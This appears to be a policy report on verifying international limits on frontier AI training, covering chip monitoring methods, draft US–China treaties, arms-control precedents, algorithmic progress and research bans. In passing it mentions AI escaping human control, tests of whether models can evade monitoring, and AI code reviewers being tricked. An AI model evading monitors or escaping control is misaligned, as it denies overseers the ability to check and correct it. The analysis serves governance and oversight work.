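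5. **Investigate anomalies.** For example, an AI company might report spending $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The monitor would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

Most alarms would be false. If the monitor checked each of 100 sites once a day, and each check had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, there would be about one false alarm a day. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand how to handle an unclear result. They also need a rule for a country that refuses to answer. In nuclear inspections, others can presume that such a country is hiding a violation.

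Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose the monitor would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. A government that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre, so the monitor's chance of catching the government is about 30%. Better checks on declared chips would not improve that figure, and finding undeclared sites is the task most likely to fail as AI gets cheaper to build.

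### Finding out what declared chips compute

#### Inspectors and cameras

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include on-site inspectors, more than include any other way of checking chip activity. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are present, that nobody has changed the cabling and that the seals are intact. Tamper-evident cameras can monitor the site between visits. But a rack of chips used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions, so inspectors also need measurements.

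#### Power measurements

Sensors can record the chips' electricity use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Analysts estimate how much computation the declared work needed and look for any excess. They also look for declared jobs that took suspiciously long, since the owner could have been running something else at the same time.

These estimates have a margin of error, which matters much more under a strict limit than under a loose one. At the useful rate given earlier, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, the owner could hide about 1.7 × 10^23 operations a day. The hidden operations would reach a limit of 10^24 in six days, but would take almost 16 years to reach 10^27. Power measurements alone could therefore support the loosest proposed bans, but not the strictest.

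#### Network taps

During large-scale training, chips constantly exchange data. A device called a network tap can record a sample of this traffic for analysts to compare with what the declared work should have produced. Taps between server racks or between servers could fit existing equipment, but they miss the traffic inside each server. To record that traffic too, engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips. Monitors can also learn little from encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

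The owner has reason to worry that a tap could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design, supervise manufacture and take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

#### Re-running declared work

A developer that saves regular checkpoints during training can give the monitor a record of the whole run. The monitor picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random and repeats them on computers it trusts, to see whether each one leads to roughly the checkpoint the developer reported. If the developer had faked 1% of the segments, a monitor that re-ran 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one fake. For a run of 100,000 segments, that would take 0.3% of the original computation.

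Re-running the declared work can give slightly different results on different machines, so the monitor has to accept near matches, and a clever cheat may be able to construct false records that pass. Re-running also shows only that the declared work is real, not that the developer declared all of it. Power measurements help fill this gap because they show whether the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did.

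The monitor needs the model's weights and the training code to repeat the work. To protect the weights and code, the two sides could set up a shared "trusted cluster". The monitor would supply and guard the computers, while the developer's country would control the rooms they are in and check everything that leaves, which would ideally be only a "pass" or "fail".

#### Mechanisms on the chip

AI chips could also keep the records themselves. A feature called secure boot prevents a chip from starting without approved system software, which could then sign a record of every job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, can let the monitor test a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology.

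This would give the monitor the most exact picture, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips are strong enough. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features in 2024 alone, and a government could put far more effort into finding them. Some flaws can't be fixed once a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust each other's chip designs, including Huawei's.

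#### Switching chips off

If no other method is convincing, the owner can cut the power and let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require this for any chips whose use the monitor cannot verify. Shutting chips down requires no new technology and reveals almost nothing, but it also stops harmless work. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year would cost about $1.75 billion.

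#### How ready these methods are

| Method | What a rival might learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Site layout, equipment and security routines | Ready |
| Power measurements | Roughly how much work the chips do, and when | Meters exist; reliable analysis does not |
| Network taps | Code, weights and user data, if the device leaks | Prototypes |
| Re-running declared work | Code, weights and training data, if the trusted cluster leaks | Methods published; trusted clusters not built |
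| Mechanisms on the chip | Almost everything, if someone breaks the security | Partial versions on sale, probably not secure enough |
| Switching chips off | Almost nothing | Ready |

Prototypes of the devices are at an early stage. According to *Fides*, an open-source project to test one kind of tap, the engineering firm Amodo Design divided the work on network taps and re-running into 17 parts and rated only four as active. Funding has also been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, less than the cost of renting 100,000 H100s for a day at $2 an hour each.

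Governments can also question a developer's staff, reward whistleblowers and use spies. These methods are ready now, and they work better when a project needs many people. The paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and the one on Google's first Gemini models lists 1,254. A secret project that used AI to do most of its research would need fewer people, so it would have fewer potential informants.

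If states signed an agreement tomorrow, they would have to rely on people, simple meters and the off switch. That could work for a complete halt, but much less well for an agreement that allowed some large training runs and forbade others, because the monitor would have to tell them apart. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with inspectors who have constant access to the chips, then allowing more uses with fewer inspections as better devices become available.

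### Three draft agreements

Proposals for an international agreement differ mainly in when they would stop development. Scher and colleagues want to stop it now. The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group where Koopmanschap and Barten work, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would stop development only when the danger is close. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would slow development over many years. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

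| | Scher and colleagues | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Potentially unsafe training, once AI is close to escaping human control | Scaling faster than agreed, with a pause in the mid-2030s |
| Threshold | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, ban from 10^24; clusters above 16 H100s only in monitored sites | No fixed amount of compute; public AI safety institutes judge when the danger is close | Pause when models reach the level of human geniuses |
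| Who joins first | United States and China | At least the United States and China | United States and China |
| Who inspects | A shared technical body, plus American and Chinese checks of their own | The member states check each other | National regulators, with checks by the other countries |
| How it ends | When people can build superintelligence safely, possibly after decades | No fixed date; a developer may proceed if it shows the risk is very low | Development resumes in stages, with superintelligence in 2040 |

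The conditional treaty requires the least of governments today, which should make it the easiest to sign. But its most important decision would require American and Chinese institutes to agree that a particular level of AI was too dangerous just as that AI was becoming extremely valuable. Governments would also need to have the checks in place by then, so they would have to build most of the system for checking compliance while they still disagreed about whether they would ever use it.

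The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids that argument by setting a number in advance, but it would impose heavy restrictions immediately. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the training compute the ban would allow. The size limit would cover clusters costing as little as about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up America's technical lead and some benefits of AI, and that the political will for it does not exist yet.

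Plan A would allow more development, so it needs more detailed checks. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says that the technology would take one to two years to develop and that the plan would track 98.5% of chips.

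Whether 98.5% is enough depends on what the agreement is for. Of the estimated 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, 1.5% is about 300,000. That many H100s in one place would pass a limit of 10^24 operations in less than two and a half hours. Plan A can tolerate such a leak better because the open projects keep advancing, and Kokotajlo expects them to stay ahead of any secret one. This is one of the plan's less certain assumptions. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of its writers had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

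### What nuclear and chemical treaties can teach

#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

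The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk, and an AI agreement could fail for the same reason. The country that is ahead wants inspections before it stops, but the country that is behind may see them as a way of keeping it behind. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. However, the gap between the two sides is smaller than in 1946, because both have advanced models and large data centres. They could therefore stop at the same time, and in stages.

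#### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency follows the daily routine that an AI monitor would need. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find and rely on seals and cameras between visits. The routine works best at declared sites. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. A 1997 protocol gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted it. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

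The IAEA's record with great powers is less encouraging. Its compulsory inspections are for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The agency also refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where each of those five countries has a veto. An AI monitor that copied this arrangement would have the least power over the United States and China, the two most important countries to monitor.

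#### START inspections

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for inspections between equals. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, each side inspected the other's nuclear bases. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. A check that reveals only "pass" or "fail" works on the same principle. Under START and an earlier treaty, American inspectors watched the gate of a Russian missile factory for about two decades. Inspectors could do the same at a chip factory.

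Counting chips is much less informative than counting missiles. Ten missiles will be roughly as dangerous next year as they are today, but ten thousand chips can train a better model once someone improves the training method. Rendall and colleagues also note that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

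Scher adds that arms treaties since the 1970s have barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring systems, such as satellites. That rule would be easy to copy in an AI agreement. Inspections under New START depended on political goodwill. They stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

#### Challenge inspections that nobody requested

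Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and that country has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. The lack of requests does not mean that every member obeyed the convention. In 2020, the convention's investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined.

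A country that requests a challenge inspection is publicly accusing another. It may have to reveal how it got its information, may face a challenge in return, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. These risks would be at least as great between the United States and China. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include challenge inspections, but given this record, the proposals should not rely on them. A fixed yearly quota, like New START's, would probably work better because visits would be routine. The monitor could choose some sites by lottery, so that neither government had to accuse the other.

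### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but they are not negotiating any limit on development. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

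Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round of dialogue in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

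The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese systems. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The channel's value depends on details the two sides have not published, such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

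On 10 November the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that the US and China had held technical-level talks on AI but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Without a text, inspectors would have nothing to check compliance against.

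Mistrust limits how far the talks can go. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, and China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

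The United Nations has wider membership but no power to inspect. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it. Neither can limit training or enter a data centre. China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has urged Washington and Beijing to talk directly, according to the Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

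Governments can start preparing the checks before they have a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. For example, the two countries could put the same power meters on a small cluster in each country and have each side try to make them give false readings. They would learn how large the margin of error is without either having to stop any training.

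## Keeping limits effective as AI gets cheaper to build

A limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows. Algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute they need, and nobody can reverse that progress once the methods are public.

### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a training run that needs N chips today will need N / r^t chips in t years to finish in the same number of days. According to Barnett, published estimates of r range from 3 to 60.

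A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 10,000 H100s for 289 days. If the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run of the same length would need about 370 chips after three years (10,000 / 27). If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the run would need about 170 chips after one year. The table shows when the run would shrink to sizes that matter for enforcement.

| Chips needed for 289 days | Why the size matters | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
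|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Satellites would probably miss the building | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | The chips fit in a shipping container | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 | The strictest treaty proposal leaves clusters of this size unmonitored | 5.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 | A single person could own the hardware | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |

The cost falls faster than the number of chips needed, because chips get cheaper too. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million today. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, as Genewein estimates, three years of threefold annual progress would bring the cost down to about $1.5 million, as would one year of 60-fold progress.

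### Why the estimates are so far apart

The low estimates agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025, Amodei guessed a factor of about 4 a year. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

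The highest figure comes from *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post about how quickly developers can match a capability that already exists. A commenter objected that the individual results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000. The commenter also thought that catching up with Grok or Llama differed from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, so one average might describe neither. The figure of 60 is therefore weakly supported. But catching up is the right thing to measure if a limit is meant to keep a known capability out of reach, since a secret developer may only want to copy a dangerous model cheaply.

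Even with good data, the estimated rate of progress depends on which capability researchers measure. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed to recognise images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, roughly a threefold drop each year. For 88% accuracy, it estimated a halving every 0.67 months. That would be a drop of more than 200,000-fold a year, which can't last. Only the newest models had come close to 88% accuracy, so there was very little history to measure. The study also found that better methods compensated more for a shortage of compute than for a shortage of data, which is a problem for a policy that relies on keeping chips scarce.

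Another measurement comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train the same small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 had made training 33 times faster by this summer. That is about a fivefold speedup per year, though some tricks that work on small models fail on large ones. An authority could reasonably plan for a three- to fivefold gain each year, provided it can tighten the limit quickly if that estimate proves too low.

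### The loss curves of November 2026

Another kind of evidence, recently published by AI companies, shows that a modest improvement in prediction can come with a very large improvement in ability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any later training, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model with the lowest loss gave it 47%.

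Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

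The speed-up may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the data may not account for a change in how the models split text into tokens. He also mentions the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

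These curves don't show whether algorithmic progress is closer to 3 or 60 times a year, because loss falls both when a developer uses more compute and when its methods improve. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. They include models that advanced the frontier. If his figure covers all the computation that California and New York count, most Claude models released this year are not "frontier models" under either state's law.

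### More from the same training, in more places

Developers can also make a model much more capable after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* compares three OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss (0.902 to 0.904). On Anthropic's version of an index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Reasoning models like o3 also spend more compute on each answer, which the current thresholds do not count.

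A limit on cluster size has a different weakness, because a developer can spread one training run over many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites exchange updates only occasionally, so they don't need the very fast connections used inside a data centre. If we ignore the efficiency lost this way, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 289 days would take 625 clusters of 16 H100s today. With threefold progress each year, it would take 24 clusters after three years. With 60-fold progress, it would take 11 after one year. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on how to spread training efficiently.

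When a developer releases a model's weights, other people can train the model further. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban additional training above 10^23 FLOP, but it would not monitor clusters of 16 H100s, which could do that much training in six months. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, Barnett thinks the authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though they would find it hard to verify that they had. A ban on open release would prevent the public from building on a developer's weights, but it would also take useful models away from small firms and independent safety researchers.

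### Adjusting the limits

#### Lower thresholds

A government could respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the threshold at the same rate, but nobody knows the rate. If it cuts the threshold threefold each year and progress is tenfold, the threshold will be 11 times too high after two years. If it cuts the threshold tenfold each year and progress is threefold, the threshold will be 11 times too low, and many harmless projects will be banned.

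An authority could measure the rate itself by having its engineers work out each year the least compute they need to match a fixed set of test results, using the best methods they know. They would have to keep their training recipe secret, and they would miss any technique that a company had not shared.

Lower thresholds also bring more owners under inspection, and they don't help with hidden sites.

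#### A limit on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they reach a specified milestone in monitoring AI. Such a limit wouldn't need constant adjustment as training methods improve, because a better method would lower the loss and bring the developer closer to the limit. But inspectors can't measure loss until there is a model to test, whereas they can count chips before a run starts.

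Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's example, reported by IT之家, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss but scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Lorica adds that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training has finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

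Companies also use different test data and tokenizers, which makes their losses hard to compare. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, with permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. This could work among companies that cooperate, but a secret project would report nothing.

#### Limits on memory

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to make distributed training harder. This could work because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model and the working data for training it, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter with common methods. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters. Halving the permitted memory would halve the maximum model size.

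A memory limit would also stop universities and hospitals from running large models on their own machines. It would encourage research on making small models more capable, which is a kind of algorithmic progress. If the limit weren't enough, governments could ask internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, but this would mean monitoring private networks, and Barnett thinks competent adversaries might evade detection.

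#### Remote access instead of chips

Governments could also limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres. Barnett favours this because it keeps the chips in a few places that inspectors can track, while still letting many people use them. It is probably the easiest of these measures to carry out, since five American companies already hold most of the world's AI computing power.

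Customers would be worse off. A hospital would have to send patient data to a data centre it doesn't own, and a country without its own data centres would depend on foreign companies that could cut it off. Cloud companies would also need to check who their customers were and what they were training, or a developer barred from buying chips could rent them instead. Chips already sold would be unaffected.

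### Restricting research

All these measures are meant to keep up with algorithmic progress. Governments could instead try to slow that progress by forbidding some research. Barnett thinks they would probably need to do this if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher explains that limits on compute alone don't stop data and algorithms from improving.

Scher asks how countries that had agreed to ban some AI research could check on each other. He does not try to settle which research should be illegal, but likely candidates are work that makes general-purpose AI more capable and work that would defeat the monitoring system, such as better distributed training. The countries would have to deal with secret government projects, known companies that mostly obey the law, and academics or small groups who continued banned research because they believed in it. Scher lists 28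 possible measures, five of which are meant to prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Candidate measures |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence searches for unknown ones; interviews with researchers and officials; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detectors; sting operations |
| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on the use of chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; statements signed by several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; records that inspectors can demand; tests for unexplained gains in capability; secure workplaces |
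| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of inference for forbidden research; review of training data; monitoring of chip activity for forbidden experiments; chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of knowledge and models (3) | Preventing AI that can do AI research; stopping such AI from spreading; protecting existing algorithms and data |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against covert projects, and automated review of code and inference to work best at declared organisations. A company could let an AI reviewer read its code and report only possible violations, without showing the code to foreign inspectors. The inspectors would still need to know that the reviewer had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

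Reviewing training runs for new methods can also limit how much a secret laboratory gains from its research. The laboratory might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips but need a large cluster to use it. If the owners of all large clusters have to submit their training code, reviewers can look for undeclared methods. The laboratory then has to build a large hidden cluster of its own or give up most of the algorithm's benefit.

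Other measures on the list are much weaker. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable. Chips that run only approved models resemble copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record. Tests can reveal unexplained improvements in a model, but researchers can't yet predict capabilities well enough to treat such improvements as proof of a violation.

#### Few researchers, but few chips too

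The best argument that a research ban could work is that few people can advance the frontier. Scher reports estimates ranging from thousands (technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers), and considers tens of thousands reasonable. If there were 20,000 such people, about 90 interviewers could see each of them twice a year, assuming each interviewer did two interviews a day for 220 days. A government would also struggle to recruit many top researchers for a secret project unnoticed, although Barnett warns that some might move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

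A legal ban would also deter most people from working on frontier research. Scher informally guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress were proportional to effort, a fall to 10% would mean that three years of progress took thirty. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the researchers who carried on would be the most determined.

The best reason to doubt that a ban would succeed is that many discoveries need little equipment. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computation costs about $1,400. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

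The other half took more compute. People in the industry also report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at large scale. A hidden group with eight chips could therefore produce plenty of promising ideas but would struggle to find out which ones mattered.

#### The cost to science

Restrictions on research would affect people who had done nothing wrong. At their strictest, Scher's measures would require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones, use computers that record their activity, and submit papers to a censor. He warns that governments could misuse the measures for political repression or excessive surveillance, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research they did not intend to restrict.

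Such damage is likely because nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. A reviewer looking for dangerous AI would probably have approved it, and one strict enough to stop it would also have stopped much harmless work. More efficient methods also reduce the cost and energy use of medical and scientific models, and some safety research makes AI more capable.

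The American government keeps sensitive nuclear research secret and can block publication of patent applications that threaten national security. But nuclear weapons design was mostly government work from the start, whereas much AI research is done in universities and public code repositories.

The case for a research ban therefore depends on how dangerous the next models are. Unless governments also halt large training runs, a ban would have these drawbacks while companies kept scaling up existing methods. If they do halt them, some restriction on research is probably necessary, and they should begin with the least intrusive measures, such as whistleblower channels and automated review of training on large clusters.

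### When AI does the research

Most of these measures assume that people do the research. Scher points out that once AI can do the experts' work, a secret project needs only compute, and inspectors have nobody to interview. AI systems that do research are also easy to copy, and small models may run on consumer hardware. Inspectors have only one advantage, which is that reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer moral and legal objections than reading everything a person writes.

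This change has begun. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's investigation of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis. If algorithmic progress has also doubled its pace, the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of 9 each year instead of 3, and the 10,000-chip run would need only 370 chips after 18 months instead of three years.

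Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In tests METR published in July, the best two of six AI models improved the NanoGPT speedrun record by about 1% and 1.5%, though newer models have since replaced both. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, that AI can handle only much shorter research tasks than well-known forecasts suggest, and that the gap is growing. However, Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

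Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. This weakens Scher's proposal to prevent the development of AI that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of training data. Governments could still apply that rule to new models, but they would also have to control existing ones.

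### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

Barnett's 15 pathways include political problems as well as technical ones. The table gives the full list, under Barnett's own ratings.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | |
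| Training thresholds | | Distributed training; research restrictions fail | Algorithmic progress; new methods and longer inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate on its own |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter or punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

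Only four of the 15 pathways are reversible, and even those can have permanent effects. According to Barnett's analysis, eight of the pathways can directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model, including the refusal of inspections. A government that refuses inspectors in January can admit them in June, but that will not undo any training its developers did in between.

Dependence on AI weakens limits more slowly. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, a halt becomes more expensive and less popular. Letting people keep using existing models, as Barnett's plan does, would reduce that cost.

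There is no clear warning before it becomes too late to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether an AI system could develop a dangerous successor by itself. For example, OpenAI could see its loss falling, but Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The public learns about new abilities even later. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and that the November model was markedly more capable than any model it had released.

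Barnett's argument for acting early would have sounded just as convincing in 2020, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to give up now. The argument is much stronger for measures that require little sacrifice and that a government can later repeal than for a ban on research, because nobody would ever know which discoveries the ban had prevented.

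## Making an agreement between rivals hold

Two governments can both want a limit on AI and still break it. Each may prefer joint restraint to a race, but each would gain by racing in secret while the other held back, and each fears that the other will do so first. For as long as the limit lasts, an agreement therefore has to make both governments expect to lose more than they gain by cheating.

### Why both sides are tempted to race

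The table shows what one country gets from each outcome. The numbers in the first three columns come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), and the last column is a further illustration. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Outcome for one country | Ordinary race | A joint race is more dangerous | Winning is also worth less | Winning is itself dangerous |
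|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

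Each side is still tempted to race alone, even if it believes that a joint race is more dangerous. That belief makes an agreement worth more, because a joint race then gives each side a payoff of only 1, but racing alone still gives 4.

Governments are less tempted to break an agreement when they have less to gain from winning the race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why the gain may be smaller than governments expect. A small technical lead may not bring military dominance, and a rival can steal the model or sabotage the project. If AI improves itself fast enough to create a large lead, people are also more likely to lose control of it, and then no country wins. Even if the winner's AI obeyed perfectly, the winner would still face the risks of misuse, a preventive attack by the loser and a gradual transfer of power to machines.

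The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On its numbers, however, a country that races always does at least as well as one that doesn't (3 against 3, or 1 against 0), so even a slightly larger prize would bring the dilemma back.

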